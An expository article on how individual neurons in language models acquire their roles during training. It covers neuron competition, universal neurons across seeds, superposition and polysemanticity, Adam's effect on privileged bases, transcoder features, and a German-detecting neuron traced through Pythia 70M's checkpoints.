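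*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) includes a small demonstration with 50 neurons and two-dimensional data. By the end of the alignment phase, every neuron either belonged to one of two groups or output zero on all the data. The weights of the neurons in both groups then grew, and the loss dropped sharply twice.

### A race between dormant neurons

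Early alignment describes how each neuron first takes up a pattern. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to the rest of training. It divides the neurons of a two-layer network into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, which are still too small to do so. The neurons influence one another only through the residual, the difference between the correct output and the network's current output. Dormant neurons barely change the residual, so each develops as if the other dormant neurons weren't there.

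The utility of a dormant neuron, U, measures how well its output would match the residual, averaged over the data. Training turns the neuron towards higher utility and also makes it grow. If ‖θ‖ is the combined length of its read and write weights, its size changes at the rate

d‖θ‖/dt = ηκU‖θ‖^(κ−1)

For an ordinary neuron, κ is 2 because its output is a read weight times a write weight, so it grows exponentially at a rate set by U. The first dormant neuron to reach a size of about 1 becomes active, and the active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. The new residual no longer contains the part they explain. The remaining dormant neurons start from the sizes and directions they have already reached and turn towards this new residual. A neuron that was approaching the first pattern can therefore take up the next one instead.

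Where κ is larger than 2, growth is faster than exponential and a head start matters far more. Suppose a unit's contribution is the product of three equal weights, q³, and two units start with q at 0.02 and 0.01. Because q grows at a rate proportional to q², training lowers 1/q by the same amount for both units. The stronger unit's 1/q starts at 50 and the weaker unit's at 100, so when the stronger unit's has fallen to 1, the weaker unit's is still 51, which puts its q at about 0.02. The weaker unit then contributes less than 0.001% of the function, compared with 20% in the earlier example.

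Kunin and colleagues apply the κ = 3 case to a simplified type of attention head. By the same formula, this case should also apply to a SwiGLU neuron with tiny weights, because the neuron multiplies a gate, a value and a write weight. Gated layers might therefore give single neurons more exclusive roles than ungated layers do, but this is an inference from the growth law, not an experimental result.

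One of the paper's experiments shows that a winner can be a group of neurons. The task was addition modulo 20, with each number represented by a shifted copy of a curve made of three waves of different strengths. A network of 18 neurons learned the strongest wave first, then the second, then the weakest. Each neuron specialised in one wave, and several neurons with different phases shared each wave. A single neuron could not have represented a wave correctly for all inputs. According to the analysis, a group needs only six neurons to learn its wave as well as possible.

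In a fully linear network, individual neurons have no separate identity, for the same reason that the residual stream has no preferred axes. Kunin and colleagues therefore had to describe the race in these networks as one between directions rather than neurons.

The two-step account provably matches gradient descent in one simple type of linear network as the initial weights approach zero. For other networks, the evidence is a close match in experiments. Real loss curves often have no visible steps, so the account may hold only under particular conditions.

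### What changes in a transformer trained with Adam

Several of those conditions fail in a language model. The initial weights are not tiny. GPT-2, for example, starts with random weights that have a standard deviation of 0.02. With 768 dimensions of normalised input, a neuron's typical value before the activation function is about 0.55, so thousands of neurons affect the residual stream from the first step.

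In the theory, x is fixed data, but the input to an MLP neuron in a transformer changes during training as the embeddings, attention heads and lower layers change. A neuron well aligned with German at one checkpoint may lose that alignment because the direction for German has moved. Neurons in different layers also receive one another's output, so they interact through more than a shared residual. Neurons that have gone silent recover more easily with GELU than with ReLU.

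Adam changes the growth law. In the two-neuron example, it would move every weight by about η per step, regardless of the weight's size. The strengths would rise with a constant gap of 0.01 and finish at about 0.712 and 0.702, which gives shares of 50.7% and 49.3%. Noise wouldn't restore the stronger neuron's advantage in this example, because the noise in a read weight's gradient is also proportional to the write weight, and Adam divides by the gradient's typical size. Both Adam and weight decay break the conservation law that Boursier and Flammarion's proof depends on.

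If every weight in the four-neuron example moved by a fixed amount per step, in whichever direction lowered the loss, each neuron would still have the same outcome as in the table. So with Adam, a neuron's starting size should matter less for what it learns, but the signs of its first responses should matter about as much as before. These calculations cover only toy cases, so the evidence from trained models counts for more.

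### The same neurons in different runs

Researchers can measure the influence of the starting weights by training the same model with several seeds and comparing the results. If the training text fully determined which detectors a model develops, and the seed changed only their positions, nearly every neuron would have a close counterpart in every other run.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared two GPT-2 models, each trained from five random seeds. For every neuron, they found the neuron in each other run of the same model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. Even unrelated layers would show some correlation, so they subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing each layer's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four runs, was above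 0.5.

| Model | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | about 1.3% (1,253 of 98,304) |
| Pythia 160M | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 small | 4.16% |

The vast majority of neurons therefore have no close counterpart, which suggests that the seed affects much more than their order. The percentages depend on a threshold that Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. Pythia 160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of neurons, so size doesn't explain why their percentages differ so much.

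The neurons that do recur tend to have recognisable roles. One fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text. Recurring neurons usually have larger weights than others in the same layer and a strongly negative bias, and they are silent on most text but occasionally fire strongly. This fits the role of the threshold in the theory, since a neuron avoids conflicting updates from text on which it is silent. But these are properties of finished models, so the negative bias could be either a cause or a result of specialisation.

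The method can't show whether one neuron or several detect a pattern within a run. Correlation ignores the scale of activations, so both neurons in the 80–20 example would count as perfect matches for a detector of the same pattern in another run. The method could also miss a feature that one neuron represents in one run and ten neurons represent together in another.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou et al., 2025) applied a similar test, using 5 million tokens, to five GPT-2 small models during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.56% at step 200,000 and 5.71% at step 300,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 roughly doubled these figures and raising it to 0.6 more than halved them, but the share rose during training at both thresholds. More than 80% of neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. This proportion was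 above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the lower-middle layers.

The roles of these neurons are therefore fairly stable later in training. But the first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through, long after the period the alignment theory describes and too late to show early turnover, such as the many short-lived German detectors in Pythia. Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all universal neurons to zero changed the predictions far more than zeroing all the others. This is hard to believe without further checks, because the others make up about 95% of the model's neurons.

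### How early the outcome is settled

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, looked for a decisive early moment in sparse autoencoders rather than in a language model's own neurons. Yang trained the autoencoders on activations from one layer of Pythia 160M, a language model that was already trained and stayed frozen. Yang then measured how consistently each autoencoder feature responded to a single part of speech.

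After 1,000 of 20,000 training steps, this consistency predicted its final value moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.41. The top tenth of features at that point finished with an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for chance. Slightly earlier, before the features had begun to separate, the correlation was only about 0.03. The "lottery" therefore happens early in training, and a feature's initial score is almost useless for predicting whether it will win.

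These results can't be applied to neurons in pre-training, because an autoencoder learns to reconstruct fixed activations, whereas a neuron learns from prediction errors while its inputs keep changing.

### Competing induction circuits

Experiments on attention heads test more directly whether the component with the strongest initial response to a pattern is the one that learns it. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that adds information about the previous token to each position. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied how such circuits form in small transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers.

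Their two-layer model had two ways to predict the second token of a pair. It could memorise which token usually follows the first, or it could use an induction head to copy the answer from earlier in the same sequence. Memorisation came first, and it removed much of the error that would have trained the induction head. If a share f of queries involves rare tokens that the model can't memorise, and a share v of the other queries has an unusual answer, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

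f + (1 − f)v

of its former size. With f = 0.1 and v = 0.2, it keeps 28%. The result is exact only in an idealised limit, with complete memorisation and a very large vocabulary. It is the same kind of competition as between the two neurons that shared one error, except that here the slower circuit still has some examples to itself. It therefore forms later instead of stopping for good.

A model with three layers and one head per layer can build an induction circuit from any two of its layers. Musat and colleagues varied the starting values of two weights, one in the circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the other in the circuit in layers 2 and 3, and recorded which circuit formed.

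| Winning circuit | Large starting weights that favoured it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | Its own |
| Layers 1 and 3 | The weight from the circuit in layers 1 and 2 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Its own, together with the weight from the circuit in layers 2 and 3 |

Only the circuit in layers 2 and 3 followed the rule that a strong start wins. The researchers explain the other two cases by pointing out that the circuits share parts. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both use the head in layer 1 to mark the previous token, so strengthening one can help the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs the same heads for different jobs. Giving it a strong start can therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which lets the one in layers 1 and 2 win. The training curves appear to support this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

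The task was artificial, and the theory holds part of each attention head fixed. MLP neurons in the same layer can't pass information to one another as these heads do, but they share inputs, errors and the later components that read their output. A neuron's own starting weights may therefore predict its eventual role just as poorly.

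## Why some features sit on single neurons and others spread over many

Competition between neurons affects which of them learn a pattern, but not whether those neurons also respond to other patterns. A model may have one neuron that fires on French but no dedicated neuron for "social security", which it recognises from several neurons that also fire on unrelated phrases. The activation function favours one feature per neuron, while a shortage of neurons and random initialisation make this less likely.

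### What the activation function changes

Suppose a layer with two hidden units has to pass on two features: whether the text is German (G) and whether the subject is plural (P). Each is 1 if true and 0 if false. The layer could store each feature on its own unit. It could also store (G − P)/√2 on one unit and (G + P)/√2 on the other, which is the same arrangement rotated by 45 degrees.

If the units are linear, the next layer can recover both features exactly whether each has its own unit or both are spread across the same units, so the loss is the same. Gradient descent isn't biased toward either arrangement. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that rotating the starting weights on both sides of such a layer rotates every later step in the same way, and the predictions stay the same. A unit that happened to match one feature would do so because of its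 starting weights.

With a ReLU on each unit and no biases, the mixed arrangement stops working:

| Text | Unit storing G − P | Unit storing G + P | Recovered G | Recovered P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| German only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Plural only | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

On text that is plural but not German, the ReLU sets to 0 a value of −0.71 that the next layer needed. No other linear readout can repair this, because the activations for "both" are exactly twice those for "plural only". A readout that correctly gives 0 for German on "plural only" text therefore also gives 0 on "both", where German is present. With one feature per unit, the ReLU changes nothing, because neither feature is ever negative.

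A feature with its own neuron also gets its own threshold. If the neuron's input is 1 on German text and at most 0.2 elsewhere, a bias of −0.2 keeps its output at zero on all other text, so that text adds no noise to the output and doesn't change the neuron's weights. A neuron that responds to several features has only one bias for all of them.

Interpretability researchers call the neurons a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress that such a basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

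### When sharing is cheap

Features may not line up with single neurons partly because a layer can have more useful features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied this problem in a small network trained to compress n features into m dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Feature i has a direction W_i in the compressed space and an importance I_i, which weights its reconstruction error in the loss. For an input x, the output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the directions W_i and b is a bias.

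When just one feature is active, with value 1, the loss summed over all features is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

The first sum gets smaller as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the false signal that feature i produces for feature j when their directions overlap. The ReLU removes the interference from negative overlaps, and a slightly negative bias cancels it for small positive ones. In a linear network every overlap adds to the loss, so representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss.

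The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can represent one feature and output the other's average value, or it can give the two features opposite directions, +1 and −1. Opposite directions reconstruct either feature perfectly when it occurs alone and fail only when both occur. If each feature occurs independently on a share f of inputs, the expected loss is f/3 − f²/4 when the network drops one feature and f²/3 when both share the dimension without biases.

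| Share of inputs with each feature | Loss when one is dropped | Loss when they share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when each feature occurs in fewer than about 57% of inputs. When each occurs in 1% of inputs, sharing cuts the loss by a factor of about 100.

Elhage and colleagues found the same shift in trained networks. A network with two dimensions, trained on five features that were always active, stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In larger networks, as features became rarer, the less important ones were the first to share dimensions, while the most important ones had their own dimensions for longer.

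The compressed layer in these experiments has no activation function, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. In separate networks trained to compute absolute values, computation also took place in superposition. Some neurons in the toy models responded to one feature and others to several.

### Sharing by accident

Polysemantic neurons can also form when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trace this to the random starting weights. They used a network much like the one above, but with at least as many hidden units as features, only one active feature per input, and a penalty on the absolute size of the hidden activations.

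Let W_ik be feature i's weight on unit k. Ignoring interference and constant factors, the weight changes at the rate

(1 − ‖W_i‖²) W_ik − λ sign(W_ik)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The growth term is proportional to the weight, while the penalty removes a fixed amount. Weights smaller than λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore shrink to zero and larger ones grow. As the feature's total strength approaches 1 this threshold rises, until only the unit with the largest weight remains.

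With m neurons, two features have a 1 in m chance of starting out strongest on the same one. If their weights there have the same sign, they interfere and one loses the neuron, but if the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both stay. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of neurons with two features followed this formula fairly well. They also found that noise in the activations can produce such neurons.

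The result depends on unusually favourable conditions. Because no input contains two features, features can share a unit without interfering. If features sometimes occurred together, the loss would favour separating them, but only weakly for rare features, because two independent features that each occur in 1% of inputs occur together in only 1 in 10,000. Language-model training also doesn't usually penalise activations in this way. And a ReLU neuron can't store a second feature as a negative activation, although a gated neuron can because its value can have either sign.

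### What each account predicts

The two explanations differ most clearly in what happens when a layer gets wider. With 256 features, superposition should no longer be necessary once the layer has 256 neurons. The formula for accidental sharing still gives 64 shared neurons at that width, four at 4,096 neurons, and one at 16,384.

The two causes of sharing also differ in which features they affect. Superposition, in which features share neurons for lack of room, should mainly affect features that are rare or do little to reduce the loss, while common and important ones get their own neurons. An accident of initialisation can put any two features on the same neuron, as long as they seldom occur at the same time. Separating features that share for lack of room would force some other feature to give up space, but separating features that share by accident would not.

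Comparing models trained from different random seeds is less informative, because which features share a neuron could vary between runs under either explanation. The small number of universal neurons in GPT-2 therefore isn't evidence for one over the other.

Both explanations can be true of the same layer. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting the biases at negative values produced many more single-feature neurons without raising the loss, even in networks with fewer neurons than features. Some of the mixing in those networks was therefore avoidable despite the shortage of neurons. The result also fits the strongly negative biases of GPT-2's universal neurons.

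Finding that a neuron responds to unrelated things doesn't show why it does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a list of neuron labels doesn't establish superposition. To support the stronger claim that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, researchers have to show that a specified readout can recover those features.

### Adam's preference for axes

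Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes even where the architecture doesn't. Attention heads are a good test because their scores depend only on the product of the query and key weights, so rotating both together leaves the model's output unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations. The pairs stayed equivalent under gradient descent, apart from rounding errors, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, their query–key products differed by 56%.

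The residual stream shows a similar effect. It has no privileged basis in principle, yet a few of its coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why, using a model with 200 million weights. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. If every feature lay in a random direction, the coordinates at each token should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to 3.

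They then tested possible causes one at a time:

- **Layer normalisation.** A version that works identically in every rotated basis left the outliers in place.
- **Numerical precision.** Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, so the model doesn't need the original axes to calculate accurately.
- **Computation inside the layers.** The researchers trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as before, but the extreme values now appeared along the layers' axes and not along the stream's.

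Adam was the most likely remaining cause, though Elhage and colleagues called the conclusion provisional. A follow-up post on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a model of 12 million weights and reported that training with plain stochastic gradient descent doesn't produce a privileged basis in the residual stream. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but applied its scaling in a rotated basis, which reduced kurtosis to nearly 3 without hurting performance.

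Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. Some structured rotations did no harm or even helped.

None of these experiments tests whether Adam makes MLP neurons more selective. A preference for axes doesn't necessarily mean one feature per axis. In the earlier example of two neurons sharing one error, Adam left them with almost equal contributions, so it spread the feature out more than gradient descent did.

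### Forcing the stream to be sparse

Researchers can also build a preference for axes into the architecture. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that keep only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates in the hidden state and set the rest to zero. They applied this restriction to every layer except the last two and phased it in over the first fifth of training. Because the rule compares individual coordinates, rotating the hidden state would change which information the model keeps.

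Takahashi and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they belong to the residual stream, not the MLP's hidden layer. Each coordinate keeps the same index in every layer and at every checkpoint, which makes it easy to follow. In a 24-layer model, coordinate 894 came to respond selectively to the token "work". It did so only in the lower layers for about the first 1,000 of 20,000 training steps, and later in nearly all layers. When the researchers added a constant to coordinate 894 during generation, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a rambling passage about a power plant and its engine.

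In the larger 24-layer model, sparsity raised perplexity on held-out text from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, although Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy on standard tests as competitive. The trace also shows when a coordinate became selective but not what made it so, because the embeddings and every attention head and MLP neuron in the lower layers can write to it.

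### Compound words and contexts in Pythia

In ordinary language models, whether a feature sits on one neuron or spreads over many depends on the layer and the kind of feature. Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models for more than 100 features, using probes limited to a chosen number of neurons. A feature that a probe can detect from one neuron may have that neuron dedicated to it, while a feature that takes several neurons to detect may be spread over them.

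"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested 21 compound words whose parts mean something different on their own, such as "social security". Many single neurons in the early layers distinguished the compound from its separate parts almost perfectly, but in a larger body of text the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B fired on "social security", each with a different set of other triggers, and some of those phrases activated a neuron more strongly than "social security" did. Adding the three activations together separated "social security" from nearly all other phrases, because no other phrase in the sample activated all three neurons strongly.

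Compound words suit superposition well because there are far too many to give each its own neuron, and their features never occur together, since only one two-token phrase can end at any given position. As indirect support, Gurnee and colleagues calculated that neurons storing many such phrases should have large read vectors and strongly negative biases, and they found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

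In the middle layers, the clearest single-neuron detectors responded to properties of a whole passage, such as being in French or a US patent. These features stay active for many tokens while grammar, topic and individual words vary, so if one shared a neuron with a feature for any of those, the two would often interfere. But these neurons rarely match a human category exactly. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many code neurons did not fire inside comments.

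A feature can need several neurons without being in superposition. A model might represent "athlete" with separate, fairly specific neurons for different sports. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models had single neurons for some facts and contexts that smaller models spread over several, but could also split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a smaller model might have one neuron for capitalised text where a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet.

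A single neuron's strongest examples can mislead too. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the polysemantic "prime factors" neuron were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those 20 would probably label it a German neuron.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

Findings like these led many researchers to study learned features instead of neurons. A transcoder is a second network that receives an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output, using a few active features from a very long list. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input instead. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the output. These correspond to a neuron's read and write vectors.

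*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they imitate. In these models' gated neurons, a large activation is close to the product of the gate and value readings, so the neuron responds most strongly along the sum of its two read vectors, or along their difference for negative activations. The paper counts a transcoder feature as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

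In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features for the smallest model and 37.1% for the largest. They fire much more often than other features, so they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all activations, respectively. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rose from near zero in the early layers to more than half by the middle layers.

Neuron features were also the more dependable part of the transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B with different seeds. At most sizes, more than half of the features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron features. They then compared how each transcoder's output and the real layer's output responded to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same,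 and all its other features together scored 0.05.

The percentages depend partly on how a transcoder is trained. When the researchers started the encoder at the neurons' directions, the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. A transcoder also has to imitate a layer made of neurons, so copying a frequently active neuron is efficient whether or not that neuron has a single meaning. Given these results, neurons are a sound unit for describing the layer's computation, but a person might still be unable to name what each one detects.

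The neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder across their whole range. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activated, but no neuron dedicated to "red" did. The transcoder's features for "red" each combined two to four neurons.

Short phrases were again the clearest exception. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself. Almost no neurons passed this test, even though probes on single neurons could separate the phrases from other text very well. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has far more neurons because it divides its MLP layers into many separate blocks, the best neuron passed for 20.1% of the phrases. Superposition predicts this increase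 when neurons are less scarce, but the models also differ in other ways.

### When to trace a single neuron

Neurons have a practical advantage over learned features for studying training. A neuron's weights exist at every checkpoint, and training updates them directly. A transcoder or sparse autoencoder usually has to be retrained for each checkpoint, so a feature may appear or vanish because of a change in the transcoder or autoencoder rather than in the language model.

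This advantage is only useful if the neuron fires mostly for the feature in question. Properties of a whole passage, in the middle layers, are good candidates. Short phrases in the early layers are harder to trace through one neuron, because a neuron that fires on "social security" also fires on other text, which may have caused any given update. It makes more sense to trace the group of neurons whose combined activation identifies the phrase. A direction in the residual stream requires an even wider search.

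Checking only a neuron's strongest activations isn't enough, because weak activations cause smaller updates that add up. If a neuron fires at 5 on one German token and at 0.5 on each of a hundred unrelated tokens, the unrelated tokens have ten times as much total activation and together could change the neuron more. Before tracing a neuron, researchers therefore need to sample its activations at every strength and estimate how much of the total comes from the feature they want to explain.

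## A neuron that detects German, followed through training

Whether a text is German is a property of the whole passage, and single neurons in the middle layers often represent features of that kind. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) follows one such neuron through the checkpoints of Pythia 70M, a model with six layers of 2,048 neurons each. The neuron is number 669 in layer 3. Layers are counted from zero, so this is the fourth layer, and two later layers can use its output.

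### What the researchers measured

To measure selectivity, Quirke and colleagues collected 10,000 activations of each neuron on German text and 10,000 on English text, all from European Parliament documents in the Pile. For each neuron, they trained a one-neuron probe on 16,000 of these activations and tested it on the other 4,000. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of German tokens it detects with the share of its detections that are German. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that labels everything German scores 0.67.

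A high F1 doesn't show that a neuron can tell German from Dutch, because the test compared German only with English. The test data were also half German, and the neuron's precision would be lower in a corpus where German is rarer. If a neuron fires on 97% of German tokens and 3% of all others, only about a quarter of the tokens it fires on would be German in a corpus that is 1% German.

To measure the neuron's importance, the researchers fixed its activation at its average on English text and recorded how much the loss rose. Later layers then received the neuron's typical output for English text.

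They also split this effect into direct and indirect parts. To measure the direct effect, they ran the model normally and saved the outputs of all later layers. They then ran it again with the neuron ablated but replaced the later layers' outputs with the saved ones, so only the neuron's own contribution to the logits changed. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and replaced the later layers' outputs with those from a run with the neuron ablated.

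Finally, they took the dot product of the neuron's write vector with each token's unembedding row, which measures how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's logit. They averaged the results over 188 common German tokens and 188 common English ones, leaving out tokens common in both languages.

### From checkpoint numbers to training steps

Quirke and colleagues date events by checkpoint number. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card, the checkpoints are step 0, ten steps that double from 1 to 512, and then every thousandth step. Numbered from zero, checkpoint 10 is step 512, and each later checkpoint n is step 1,000 × (n − 10).

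| Checkpoint | Step | Tokens so far | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 1.1 billion | Loss falls sharply on German, English and the German trigrams; most German detectors peak |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | Neuron 669 has reached an F1 of 0.9 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 10.5 billion | Most other detectors have lost much of their selectivity |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21 billion | Ablating neuron 669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
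| 30 | 20,000 | 42 billion | Neuron 669 reaches an F1 of 0.97; the trigrams begin to depend on it |
| 100 | 90,000 | 189 billion | Ablating neuron 669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

The conversion is an inference, but it fits the researchers' remark that the changes around checkpoint 10 coincide with warm-up, which lasted for the first 1,430 steps according to He and colleagues. Biderman and colleagues replaced an older release of Pythia in March 2023. That older release lacked the extra early checkpoints, so its checkpoint 10 would fall near step 10,000, long after warm-up.

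The checkpoint numbering also distorts the curves. Checkpoints 0 to 5 cover only 16 steps, but later in training, every five checkpoints cover 5,000. The loss of selectivity between checkpoints 10 and 15 looks steep even though it took about 4,500 steps.

### The detectors that came and went

Of the model's 12,288 neurons, 229 detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some checkpoint. Most peaked around step 512 and soon lost the ability. Choosing neurons by their best score makes some later decline likely, but it doesn't explain why so many peaked around the same step.

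Ablating one of these neurons at a time usually had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Quirke and colleagues don't know why the model learned so many detectors that it barely used. They compare the detectors to neurons in image classifiers, some of which respond to a single class early in training and later stop.

One explanation, which nobody has tested on these neurons, is that they were useful but redundant. While the model underestimates common German words in German passages, training adjusts every neuron that is slightly more active on German in a similar way. Once the neurons have jointly removed most of that error, these adjustments shrink, and training on other text can make many of the neurons respond to something else. Ablating all of them together at step 512 would help test this explanation.

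The task may also have been easy for early detectors, since many German words never occur in English. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another model. At initialisation and at step 1,000, the neurons most specific to a concept were most common in the first layer, where they could respond to the words themselves. By step 100,000, these neurons were distributed very differently across the layers, and the early layers held less information about a text's language.

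### What neuron 669 did first

Neuron 669 also mostly formed around step 512, but it kept improving until about step 20,000. A few of the other detectors also lasted and gradually became important.

The neuron's write vector strongly favoured common German tokens. This fits the covariance calculation, in which training turns the write vector of a slightly German-selective neuron towards common German words. The calculation also predicts a push against common English words, but the write vector's average effect on common English tokens stayed close to zero throughout training. Raising only the German logits still makes the English tokens less likely, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

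The push to raise the probability of common German words is therefore a plausible reason the neuron formed, but the neuron's effect on the loss was small for a long time. At step 10,000, ablating it increased the loss on German text by only 0.4%. Either its boost to those words was weak or other parts of the model were already providing most of the same boost.

The earliest readings of the write vector are also uncertain because the unembedding was changing. For write vector w and token row u, the change in their dot product between two checkpoints is

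Δw·u + w·Δu + Δw·Δu

A rising score can come from a change in either the neuron's write vector or the unembedding row. In the larger Pythia models that He and colleagues studied, the unembedding rows reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600. A researcher could try to separate the two effects by reading an early write vector through a later unembedding. He and colleagues did this with whole hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia 1B. Using the final unembedding raised accuracy at choosing the right verb form from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when they first rotated that unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible. The result for a write vector could depend just as much on how the two checkpoints are aligned.

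### Trigrams first, dependence later

The neuron's later role involves trigrams, which are sequences of three tokens. Quirke and colleagues searched German text for places where ablating neuron 669 substantially worsened the model's predictions through its effect on later layers. They kept 189 trigrams that the intact model predicted well and for which this indirect effect exceeded the direct one. To check that the trigram itself was responsible rather than the rest of the passage, they also placed each one after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common in German.

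The model learned almost all of these trigrams around step 512 and improved on them only slightly afterwards. Until about step 20,000, ablating neuron 669 hardly changed the loss on them. The effect then grew gradually until ablation more than doubled the loss. Doubling the loss squares the probability, so a token predicted at 80% would drop to 64% and one at 50% to 25%.

Quirke and colleagues call the result a contextual n-gram circuit. Later MLP layers recognise the beginning of a common German phrase and continue it, but only if neuron 669 signals that the text is German. Although a single neuron detects German, the phrase detectors don't correspond to individual neurons.

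Quirke and colleagues also introduce a more general term, the second-order circuit, for a circuit that forms from parts the model has already learned. An earlier abstract of theirs called this a "hierarchical feature". The order of events fits poorly with the quantization model, in which abilities arrive in separate jumps that each lower the loss. Here the connection formed slowly and brought no visible gain on the trigrams. Quirke and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the quantization model, and a smooth median over 189 trigrams could still hide sudden changes in individual ones.

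### Why the connection might form

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference. If the model stores phrases in superposition, unrelated English text may partly activate a German phrase detector.

A simplified detector shows how this could work. The detector, a ReLU neuron, receives 1 from its German trigram and 0.9 from an English phrase with an overlapping representation. At first its bias is −0.5 and it receives no input from neuron 669. Later its bias is −1.5 and it also receives 1 whenever neuron 669 is active.

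| Text | Before the connection | After the connection | After, with neuron 669 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| German trigram | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overlapping English phrase | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The response to the trigram doesn't change, which would explain why the trigram loss didn't improve. The benefit is on the English phrase, where the detector no longer favours a German continuation. Ablation, which did nothing before, now silences the detector. (In the real model the damage is only partial.)

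Ordinary training updates could produce this change. Errors on the English phrase would lower the bias. Updates on the German trigram would turn the read vector towards an input that contains neuron 669's write vector, which would increase the detector's weight on the German signal. The delay also makes some sense, because relying on a German signal that often fails on German text would block correct predictions.

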